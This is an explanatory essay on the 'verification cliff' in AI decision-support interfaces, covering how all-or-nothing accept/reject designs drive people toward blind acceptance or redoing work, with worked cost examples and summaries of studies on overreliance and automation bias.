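# All-or-nothing acceptance of AI results, and the alternatives to it in decision-support interfaces

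## What is the verification cliff, and which interfaces have one?

A decision-support tool is software that helps a person make a decision that the person remains responsible for. Early tools returned a score, a warning or a ranked list of diagnoses. Tools that run on large language models now often return finished work, such as a completed form, a statistical analysis or a program. The person must decide what to do with that work, and the interface determines the options.

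Suppose a bank analyst needs ten values from a company's annual report, such as revenue and net debt. A tool fills in all ten fields, without page numbers, and shows two buttons, "accept" and "reject". To check the revenue figure, the analyst has to open the report, find the income statement, work out whether the bank wants the figure for the group or for one division, and compare. This is the same work as extracting the value by hand, except for the typing. An analyst who checks all ten values this way gains almost nothing from the tool, so in practice the analyst either accepts the values without looking or rejects them and does the extraction by hand.

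The verification cliff is the jump between accepting a result unchecked and redoing the work, when there is no way to check the result with less effort than redoing it. An all-or-nothing interface lets a person only accept or reject a result as a whole. The unit of acceptance is the smallest piece of an AI result that a user can accept, change or refuse separately. For the analyst, it is the full set of ten values. Verification effort is the time and work a person needs to find out whether a result, or a part of it, is right.

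Now suppose that nine of the values are right and one is wrong. "Accept" puts a false number into the bank's records, and "reject" throws away nine good ones. The size of the unit decides how often this happens. If each value is right with probability 0.95, and errors are independent, all ten are right with probability 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. Four sets in ten then contain at least one error, although the tool gets 95% of values right. (In real documents errors tend to cluster, since one misread table can spoil several values, and clustering makes flawless sets somewhat more common than this.)

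Whether an interface has a verification cliff depends on how hard the result is to check, not only on how much the user must accept at once. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that answers whether a path leads through a maze. If the system returns a bare "yes", the user has to solve the maze to check it. If the system also draws the path, the user can check the answer by following the line. The user accepts or rejects the whole answer in both versions, but only the bare "yes" has a cliff. Smaller units don't necessarily remove the cliff either. Ten separate "accept" buttons without page numbers would give the analyst ten small cliffs, though the analyst could at least check only net debt and accept the headcount unchecked. A spell checker has practically no cliff, because its unit is one word and the user can check it at a glance. A thousand-line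 code change that a programmer must approve in one piece usually has one, and so does a diagnosis that comes without the findings behind it.

### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers use "reliance" to describe whether people follow or override an AI recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe trust, by contrast, as an attitude towards a system that builds up over time. They note that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when there are other pressures, such as a shortage of time. For example, an analyst who distrusts the extraction tool may still accept its output when short of time.

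Overreliance means accepting an AI result that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring one that is right. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. An analyst who shows automation bias accepts no wrong values if all ten happen to be right, while one who makes a genuine check can still miss a mistake and accept a wrong value. The essay *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* argues that language models make the problem worse because they write code that looks plausible even when it is faulty.

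Schoeffer and colleagues put the relation between reliance and results into a short formula:

final accuracy = correct acceptances + correct rejections,

with each term as a share of all decisions. Their example has ten yes-or-no decisions and an AI system that gets seven of them right. A person who accepts everything ends at 70%. A person who rejects everything ends at 30%, because rejecting a "yes" amounts to answering "no". A person who accepts exactly seven recommendations can end at 100%, if those are the seven right ones, or at 40%, if they are the three wrong ones and four of the right ones. The number of acceptances therefore reveals little about the quality of the decisions. What counts is whether the person can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and that depends on how hard they are to check.

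The formula also shows how laboratory tasks differ from the bank's work. A user who rejects a tool's answer to a yes-or-no question is left with the other answer, but one who rejects ten extracted values still has to find them, which is an afternoon of work. Schoeffer and colleagues note that researchers have studied yes-or-no decisions the most, so experiments probably understate how much work it takes to reject what a tool produces when it delivers documents or code.

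Researchers also dispute what "appropriate" reliance should mean. Fok and Weld distinguish between grading reliance by its outcome and grading it by the user's strategy. Under outcome grading, a user relied appropriately if they accepted a right result or rejected a wrong one. Under strategy grading, a user relied appropriately if following the AI was the better policy given what they could expect beforehand. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and follows an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time, but the system is wrong in this instance. The person's reliance was inappropriate under outcome grading but not under strategy grading, which most readers will prefer.

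Accepting ten values unread can therefore be the right choice for the analyst. If the tool errs less often than the analyst, doing the work by hand makes the records worse. The analyst can judge this only with error rates for this kind of document, which an interface with only two buttons doesn't provide. Even then, an average error rate doesn't help the analyst find the one wrong value. Grading by outcome instead requires a known right answer, which an experimenter has and the analyst does not. Passi and colleagues report that most studies grade by outcome anyway. They also report that most studies, if not all, treat an AI output as either fully right or fully wrong, which leaves out partly correct outputs such as a set of ten values with one error.

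Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the person improve on the AI's unaided decisions. A reviewer who catches one in three of the AI's errors and leaves its correct decisions unchanged meets this standard.

### The status of the name

No standard source appears to use "verification cliff" for the jump between blindly accepting an AI's result and redoing the work. The nearest published phrase has a different meaning. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) tested whether language models can pick out their own correct answers without a human reviewer. On 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of the problems, but chose a correct one on only 41.9%.

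Other writers have used similar terms for related problems. *The Automation Cliff Edge* (Pan, 2026) describes teams that automate 70% of a process and get worse outcomes, because the automation makes the remaining 30%, which humans do, impossible to do well. Accounting Today's *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send* uses "reliability cliff" to mean the loss of the hesitations in a junior accountant's work that show a reviewer where to look. Seb Murray, writing for MIT Sloan, treats the gap between fast AI output and slow human verification as an economic problem for firms. All three are relevant to why checking fails, but none examines the choice between "accept" and "reject" on its own.

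The relevant research uses the terms "overreliance", "appropriate reliance", "automation bias" and "levels of automation". A more recent term is "co-audit", which *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar et al., 2024) uses for tools that help people check AI-generated content.

### Older roots

The problem is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about operators of chemical plants and other industrial processes who had to monitor a computer that now controlled the process for them. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Engineers install the computer, she observed, because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether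 they look acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak for the task in the first place, the operator has no good basis for judging that either.

Bainbridge described both sides of the cliff, although she did not present them as a pair. She cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She also knew of a plant where operators would switch the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She proposed that a computer whose decisions a person must monitor should make them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. An operator who disagrees could then trace the decision back to the point where the disagreement starts.

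Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, came closest to describing the all-or-nothing interface. David Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre, analysed a hypothetical expert system, the kind of rule-based program that firms were then building to imitate specialists. The machine directs the gathering of data and proposes a solution, and the user may ask for a justification before accepting or overriding it. The user formally has full authority, but Woods argued that a user who can only accept or reject is in a double bind between responsibility and authority. Some users will always reject the solution, if necessary by finding grounds to call the machine unreliable. Others will give up their responsibility and never overrule the machine, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. A doctor who calls in a human specialist does not face this bind,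 since authority and responsibility usually pass to the specialist together.

Woods quoted an account of circuit designers whose software forced them to choose: "Let the machine do all the work or do all the work himself." When the program left five wires unconnected, the engineer had to finish the job without knowing why the program had placed anything where it did, so he had to rethink the whole layout. Woods also objected to having users check the machine's solution by working out their own and comparing the two. He argued that this makes the person a duplicate of the machine, when a useful partner would bring something different.

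His case rests mostly on argument. He cited earlier observations of the double bind with simpler decision aids, but admitted that very little was known about how well people filter a machine's solutions. He wanted the person to make the plan and the machine to offer "informative counsel" on it instead of solutions. The machine would warn when the plan lacks a precondition, remind the person of relevant facts, and report likely side effects.

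*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes the alternatives on a scale of ten levels. At level 2 the computer lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts first and at most informs the person afterwards. The bank's two buttons correspond to level 5, one of many possible arrangements. The model also separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a designer may automate each to a different degree. For example, a tool could find the ten relevant passages in the annual report by itself and leave the analyst to read off the values.

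The usefulness of such scales to designers is in doubt. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with fellow researcher Kaber that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It is safer to use the scale as a list of possible arrangements than to predict which one will work.

### Ways to change an all-or-nothing interface

To remove the cliff, a designer can shrink the unit of acceptance, as Kazemitabaar and colleagues did when they split a data analysis into steps that the user can check and correct one at a time. The designer can also make verification easier, but that alone may achieve little, because people still have to do it. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with conversational AI, counted only 3 attempts to verify the data in 60 sessions. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking language-model answers about food science,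 makes the same point in general terms ("Evidence availability does not ensure scrutiny"). It lists remedies that direct the user's attention, including highlights on uncertain passages and cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think before they can see or accept the AI's answer. Two further changes alter who decides. Under deferral, the system follows a rule to settle some cases itself and pass the others to a person. A system without a verdict supplies evidence or criticism and leaves the conclusion to the user, much as Woods proposed.

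| Change | What the analyst would get | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller unit of acceptance | Ten values to accept, correct or refuse one by one | Each check still costs a search through the report, and ten clicks can be as thoughtless as one |
| Cheaper checking | A link from each value to the line in the report where it stands | The analyst may never open the links |
| Directed attention | A mark on the two least certain values, or a request to estimate revenue before seeing the tool's figure | Errors in unmarked values may slip through, and forced pauses take time |
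| Deferral | Only the values that the tool cannot settle with enough confidence | Nobody sees the errors that the tool makes with confidence |
| No verdict | The relevant passages, or objections to values that the analyst has entered | The analyst does more of the work and saves less time |

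## Why would a yes-or-no choice lead people to accept blindly or start over?

People may accept blindly or start over because they are weighing the time each option takes. If checking a result takes nearly as long as doing the work, a person who values their time will either accept the result unchecked or do the work manually.

The all-or-nothing pattern could also come from habit, if people accept a result because it is already on the screen. An interface that makes checking easier helps people who weigh whether checking is worth the effort, but it may do nothing for those who never think to check.

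### Acceptance as a choice about effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) sets out the first account. Designers had hoped that people would catch more wrong answers if the AI system explained itself, but earlier experiments had mostly found no such effect, and many researchers blamed cognitive bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the cause was the tasks used in the experiments. In one earlier study, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage that the question was about. In another, people who were guessing the calories in a photographed meal could check the AI only by guessing the calories of each ingredient and adding them up. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that when checking takes as much effort as the task, people will often skip it and either rely on the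 AI or do the task alone, which is the verification cliff, although the paper doesn't use that term.

In this framework, people compare strategies, though not necessarily consciously. Relying on the AI takes almost no effort but sometimes gives a wrong answer. Solving the task alone or verifying the AI's answer takes more effort but gives a better chance of being right. Overreliance should therefore fall when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task, or when a right answer earns more.

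The researchers tested this with mazes in five studies, with a total of 731 participants recruited online. Each maze had four exits, and participants had to find the one they could reach from the start. Small mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and large ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right exactly 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path drawn into the maze, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted, which would be 25% if they guessed at random.

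| What changed | Mazes | Overreliance | Size of the difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of small ones, suggestion only | – | Higher | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Drawn path added to the suggestion | Small | No clear difference | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Drawn path added to the suggestion | Medium | No clear difference | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Drawn path added to the suggestion | Large | Lower | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
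| Drawn path instead of written directions | Medium | Lower | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Drawn path instead of written directions | Large | Lower | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Large | Lower | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

(The differences are on the scale of the statistical model, not in percentage points.)

Written directions such as "left, up, right" contain the same path as the drawing, but the reader has to trace them through the maze step by step. Participants given written directions accepted about as many wrong suggestions as those given no explanation. In a small follow-up, the drawn path turned blue wherever it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

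The last study measured how much people would pay for an explanation. Its 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with the suggestion alone and earning fewer for solving one with an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. The stakes were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

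These results show that effort and reward affect overreliance, at least in mazes. But the drawn path exposed every error, which few real explanations do. Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried questions about Wikipedia passages, and stopped two studies early because the effect did not seem large. They concluded that the "hard" version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy because many participants skimmed for key words. This fits their theory, but they came up with it after seeing the data. They also measured only how often people accepted wrong suggestions, so the studies test for blind acceptance but not for starting over. A participant who rejected a wrong exit may have checked the AI's path or solved the whole maze from scratch.

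### Which results can a person check cheaply?

*In Search of Verifiability* generalizes the maze finding. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI system reached its answer, for example by listing the features of a loan application that influenced it most. A loan officer may find the list reasonable and still not know whether the applicant will repay.

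Fok and Weld take their model for a useful explanation from computer science, where some problems are very slow to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. Similarly, a path through a maze is easier to check than to find. If the AI doesn't show the path, Fok and Weld write, the person "must adopt a policy of blind trust or disregard the AI's advice".

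Even a poor AI system can be useful if its answers are easy to check. In their example, a person who classifies images correctly 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations reliably show when it is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers, classifies the remaining images alone, and is right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases.

To support the claim, Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from published experiments. In all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people also achieved it with just the AI's answer and its confidence score. However, Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already known when they did so, so the list illustrates the theory more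 than it tests it.

They also argue that most real tasks don't let people verify an answer quickly, whatever the explanation. Suppose an AI labels a film review "positive" and highlights the sentences that praise the special effects. The highlights look convincing, but only someone who reads the whole review will see that it ends by calling the film terrible. Other answers can't be checked yet, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A visibly bad explanation doesn't save much time either, because the answer may still be right and the person has to solve the problem from scratch to find out.

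By contrast, if an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can check the answer at a glance. The bank's ten values can be checked the same way, because a line in the annual report shows whether each one is right. The analyst has to choose between accepting the values blindly and starting over only because the tool doesn't show those lines. If the tool instead predicted whether the company would default on its debts, no link to a source could make the prediction easy to check.

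### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tool fills in ten fields, and each is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Redoing a field by hand takes 3 minutes and checking one takes 2.5. Checks catch every error, and redone fields contain none. An uncaught error causes L minutes of trouble later.

On average, half a field is wrong (10 × 0.05), so accepting everything costs 0.5L minutes. Redoing everything costs 30 minutes. In an all-or-nothing interface, a single error forces the user to redo all ten fields. About four sets in ten contain an error (more exactly, a share of 0.401), so checking everything costs on average

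10 × 2.5 + 0.401 × 30 = 37 minutes.

A user who stops at the first error makes about eight checks on average, which lowers the cost to about 32 minutes. Both figures are above 30, so checking everything never pays, however much an error costs. The user should accept when 0.5L is below 30 and redo the work when it is above. At L = 60 the best behaviour therefore jumps from spending no time at all to spending half an hour. (Between about L = 55 and L = 62 it pays to check a few fields and accept the rest if those are right, but this saves about half a minute at most.)

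Either of two interface changes, or both together, would make checking worthwhile. If users could correct single fields, fixing an error would take 3 minutes instead of 30. A link from each field to its source would cut the time for a check from 2.5 minutes to 0.5.

| Interface | Cost of checking everything | Checking beats accepting when L is above |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, slow checks | 32 minutes | (Redoing is always cheaper than checking) |
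| Single fields correctable, slow checks | 26.5 minutes | 53 |
| All-or-nothing, fast checks | 16 minutes | 32 |
| Single fields correctable, fast checks | 6.5 minutes | 13 |

The cliff has two causes. The interface combines ten fields into one decision, and each check takes nearly as long as the work. The slow checks matter more here, since fast checks alone save 16 minutes and correctable fields alone save 5.5. If fields are correctable but checks are still slow, a user whose errors set them back slightly more than 53 minutes still has to go from no effort to 26.5 minutes of effort, a jump barely smaller than the original.

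However, grouping fields into a single yes-or-no choice matters more as the number of fields grows. When ten fields must be accepted or rejected together, checking them is faster than redoing them only if each check takes less than about 2.2 minutes. For thirty fields, the limit drops to about 1.2 minutes, because 79% of sets that size contain at least one error, compared with 40% of ten-field sets. If the user can correct fields individually, the limit is 2.85 minutes regardless of the number of fields.

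Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derived similar jumps from a more general model. Their worker chooses what share of tasks to hand to an AI and how much effort to put into verifying the results. For any given level of verification, the worker's benefit rises or falls in a straight line with the share delegated, so the best share is always none or all. The worker ends up in one of three modes: manual work, unchecked delegation or delegation with checking. A tiny difference in how well two workers verify can put them in different modes. The jumps become gradual if Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows at an increasing rate as the worker delegates more. When they instead made corrections 20% less burdensome, the three modes stayed essentially the same.

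Their model also separates the worker's losses from the employer's. If an uncaught error means a loss of 100 minutes for the bank but only 20 for the analyst, the analyst in the example does best to accept the values, although the bank would prefer them redone. Huang and colleagues show that a better AI can make this worse, because some workers who are poor at verifying then switch from careful manual work to unchecked delegation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends the argument to whole economies: the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, so firms have a growing incentive to use unchecked output. Both papers are theoretical and do not test whether workers or firms behave this way.

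### What happens when the assumptions fail?

If errors cluster, more sets are error-free, even though the average stays at half an error per set. This helps in the all-or-nothing interface because fewer sets need a full redo. If fewer than one set in six contains an error, even a user who always checks all ten fields spends less time than one who redoes every set. In an extreme case, one set in twenty is wrong throughout and the others are perfect. A user who knows this can check one field to judge the whole set, and spend an average of 4 minutes per set. Where users can correct single fields, clustering doesn't change the average time needed to check every field and fix the errors, because the average number of corrections stays the same.

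Missed errors have the opposite effect. If checks catch only 80% of errors, the total for checking with correctable fields and slow checks is 26.2 + 0.1L minutes. At L = 60 that is 32 minutes, more than accepting or redoing, so the best choice again jumps straight from one to the other. Slow checks that catch less than about 88% of errors are worth making at no value of L, while fast checks that catch 80% are still worth making from about L = 16 to L = 238. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives the general rule for automated checks between AI agents, and it also applies to people. In their case, a better check is worth making only if the extra time it takes is no more than the loss from an error, times the probability of an error that the check could catch, times the extra share of errors it catches.

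A rate of 80% may be optimistic. To show how to fit their model to data, Huang and colleagues used records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI help. A case counted as right only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels. The clinician got 17 cases right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15. By the model's estimate, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, although verifying took 62% as long as reading a case alone. That estimate rests on one more correct case than the AI got alone, and Huang and colleagues present it as an illustration, not as a test of the model.

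Users may also misjudge how accurate the tool is. Someone who believes that each field is right with probability 0.98 expects to lose 0.2L minutes by accepting, and so accepts everything up to about L = 130. At L = 100 this user expects to lose 20 minutes but really loses 50, compared with 30 for redoing the work. Someone who believes the probability is 0.90 starts redoing the work at about L = 30, long before that is the better choice. These misjudgments do less harm when fields can be corrected and checks are fast. The user who believes 0.98 then starts checking at L = 28 instead of 13, and soon learns from checking how often the tool is wrong, which a user who accepts everything unread does not.

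The assumption that manual work is error-free favours redoing. If people get 2% of fields wrong by hand, the switch from accepting to redoing moves from L = 60 to L = 100. If they get 5% wrong, as the tool does, a rational user always accepts because redoing doesn't reduce errors.

### Habit and anchoring as the rival account

The example does not require any bias, but a long tradition of research explains why people accept results without calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises human factors research on two kinds of error that such shortcuts can lead to: errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

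A related mechanism is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, even after thinking the matter over. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI advice influenced pathologists' final judgements more when they were under time pressure. Pathologists who reported more experience relied on the advice less but, according to the study, may also ignore good advice.

Many findings fit both the idea that people take mental shortcuts and the idea that they calculate whether checking is worth the effort. Time pressure makes checking harder, so people who calculate would also accept more AI results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links shortcuts to an experiment in which people corrected fewer AI errors when correcting took extra effort, but people who calculate would be expected to do the same. The two accounts differ more clearly over explanations that contain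 nothing useful. Such explanations should make no difference if people calculate, but should lead them to accept more wrong answers if the mere presence of an explanation creates trust. In the maze experiments, the written directions were of little practical use and did not increase overreliance, which favours the idea that people calculate. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which empty explanations raised trust in a recommender system almost as much as real ones did.

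Incentives offer another test. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, wrote the cost account as a rule for a single decision. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − effort / (reward + penalty),

where P(AI) and P(human) are the probabilities that the AI and the person are right, and the rest are the cost of solving the task, the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one. Suppose solving a task takes effort worth 20 cents, a right answer earns a dollar and a wrong one costs a dollar. The last term is then 0.1, and a person who is right 80% of the time will accept answers from an AI that is right only 70% of the time. The person knows this and still chooses well by their own standards. If the stakes rise or the effort falls, the gap shrinks. According to the cost account, then, higher pay for right answers should reduce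 overreliance.

If the strictest version of the bias account is right, pay should make little difference, because people do not notice that they have a decision to make. The effect of the 50-cent bonus in the maze experiments counts against that version. It doesn't rule out a milder one, in which people accept by default but money can prompt them to stop and think.

Holstein and colleagues tried a different kind of incentive with 180 participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants either followed the AI's suggestion or classified the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had classified the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had classified the image themselves and the AI had low confidence on it. Participants followed 50.5% of the AI's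 suggestions in the first group, 13.0% in the second and 19.9% in the third.

That drop is less impressive than it looks, because the bonus paid people directly for not pressing "follow". In the second group, 45% of the answers that participants supposedly worked out themselves matched the AI's suggestion, compared with 17% in the first group. Some of these matches were genuine agreement, but participants also wrote that they had chosen to "solve" images just to collect the bonus. Overall accuracy was similar across the three groups, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. Accuracy on images where people tend to outperform the AI is better evidence. It rose from 49.9% in the first group to 57.3% in the third, but fell slightly in the second. A bonus can therefore get people to think for themselves when it targets the right cases, but otherwise it may only make them appear to. Both bonuses also led participants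 to reject more suggestions on images where the AI was more accurate than people.

The theory that users weigh the effort of checking against the expected loss from an error is hard to disprove. If a user skips a ten-second check, its defenders can always reply that the user expected few errors or cared little about them. Nobody observes these beliefs and preferences directly, so almost any behaviour fits some version of the theory. Only experiments that change the effort or the reward and hold everything else fixed can count against it. It differs most from the habit explanation when an error is serious, the user knows that the tool makes mistakes, and a check takes seconds. Users who weigh effort against loss will then check, but users who accept out of habit won't unless something interrupts the habit.

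## Do people really behave this way?

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the bank analyst's work. In it, 2,784 US residents checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with one value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked the value correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong and how.

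The researchers varied three things, creating eight groups. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked one incorrect, and the other half only had to mark it. The AI's first three values were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. Half could also win a 75 pence bonus, on top of their fixed pay of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where everyone saw four wrong values and three right ones.

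| What varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Having to type in the right value | Participants corrected less, accepted more wrong values and rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% without the requirement |
| First three values all wrong instead of all right | No meaningful difference in accuracy, corrections or either kind of error |
| Chance of a bonus | No meaningful difference, though corrections rose slightly |

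Participants objected less often when they had to type a correction, as the effort account predicts. The added effort was small, because a participant who spots a wrong value by comparing it with the table usually has the right one in view already and can type it in seconds. Participants accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was two percentage points higher. After statistical adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent, the difference in accuracy disappeared but the drop in corrections remained. The requirement may have improved some decisions, because a person who can't find a better value in the table has a reason to withdraw the objection. Rejecting ten extracted values takes the analyst far more effort than typing one number, so the effect on acceptance could be larger there, but the experiment didn't test this.

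The bonus result is only weak evidence against the effort account, because the bonus was so small. A one-in-ten chance of 75 pence is worth 7.5 pence for the whole task, while the maze experiments paid up to 50 cents for each correct answer. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, in which case more money couldn't have helped.

The early errors should have mattered under both accounts. Someone who weighs effort against loss should check more after three wrong values in a row, and someone who goes by first impressions should trust the AI less from then on. Neither happened, but participants apparently got no feedback on their answers, so they could learn only from the errors they noticed.

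Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong values and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more right values. This may be bias, since liking AI has no bearing on whether a number matches a table, or people who like AI may expect it to make fewer mistakes and so have less reason to check. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Attitudes also can't be assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

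The sceptics' advantage also depended on how often this AI was wrong. In an invented example, a sceptic catches 70% of wrong values and accepts 70% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 55% and accepts 80%. When four of seven values are wrong, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 66%. When the AI gets 95% of values right, the sceptic stays at 70% and the enthusiast rises to 79%.

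Participants made some effort to check the values, spending an average of 48 seconds on each of these tables. Accepting all seven values would have given an accuracy of 43%, and rejecting all seven 57%. How often participants caught an error depended on the kind of check it required. They caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of values that broke a rule about which figures count. The table was on the same screen as the AI's value, so participants could spot a misspelt number at a glance, and there was no verification cliff for such errors. Spotting a broken rule required an understanding of emissions accounting, and most participants accepted the wrong value.

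### When accepting almost everything is the better policy

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors of otology and ten residents to diagnose 100 images of eardrums as showing a chronic infection with a hole in the eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, the same clinicians diagnosed the images again, this time with an AI's diagnosis shown. The AI gave no confidence score or explanation, and it was right on 95 of the 100 images.

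In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and rejected it in 104. Their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted and in 31.7% of those where they rejected.

| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Accepted when they disagreed | Right after accepting | Right after rejecting |
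|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 50 of 76 | 48 of 50 | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 157 of 187 | 152 of 157 | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 188 of 236 | 179 of 188 | 8 of 48 |

A clinician who copied the AI every time would have scored 95%, more than any of the three groups achieved. The clinicians were much better than chance at judging when to reject the AI. The published counts imply that in these disagreements they rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses but only about 15% of its right ones. But the AI made so few mistakes that they still rejected between 64 and 69 right diagnoses while accepting 16 wrong ones, so underreliance was about four times as common as overreliance.

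Across the 1,300 readings, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong. The AI could have caused at most 13 of those 46 errors. In the other 33 cases, the AI gave the same correct diagnosis that the clinician had first made, but the clinician still switched to a wrong one. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to normal variation between two readings by the same person. That variation may also account for some of the 384 improvements. Because everyone did the unaided reading first, some may also be due to what the clinicians learned in the three months between sessions.

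The 95% figure probably overstates the AI's performance as well. The researchers kept only images on which two experts had independently agreed, which removed the hardest cases, and they left out completely healthy ears.

Saving effort is also unlikely to explain the high acceptance in this study. Clinicians took a median of 3 seconds per image both with and without the AI, so diagnosing an image afresh took almost no effort. They presumably accepted the AI's answer because they thought it was more likely to be right, or because it influenced how they saw the image.

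### Accepting without checking

The 20 participants in *Vibe Visualizing*, who had no training in data analysis or design, came closer to blind acceptance. Each used ChatGPT, with no time limit, for three tasks, such as making a chart to show a film investor which genres perform best. Across 60 sessions, they made 3 attempts to verify data, mainly by asking ChatGPT how it had calculated something, which still relied on the AI to check itself.

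Participants had good reason to check the charts. In 26 of the 60 sessions, at least one chart was unusable or nearly so, or the participant wrote down something false about the data. Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and takings, but the charts showed opposite trends because ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures in one and added them up in the other. Several participants said they distrusted ChatGPT, and one of them said it sometimes gets "pretty big things wrong". Yet on a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their confidence in its output at 3.73 on average and their intention to verify it at only 2.93.

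Participants did react to problems they could see. They asked ChatGPT to clear up a cluttered chart 16 times, although 11 of these attempts failed. But an average that should have been a total doesn't look wrong, and a novice may not know that there was a choice to make. Every participant also received the same $20 gift card, so nothing depended on the result. The effort account and habit can therefore both explain why they didn't check. The study does show that people may leave a result unchecked even when they can do more than accept or reject it, since participants could have asked for any explanation or change in the chat.

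Professionals accept wrong results too. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments, 11 of them in healthcare, with 19,774 participants in total. In one of the healthcare experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In another, by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI but relied on it anyway, much as the novices distrusted ChatGPT but used its charts.

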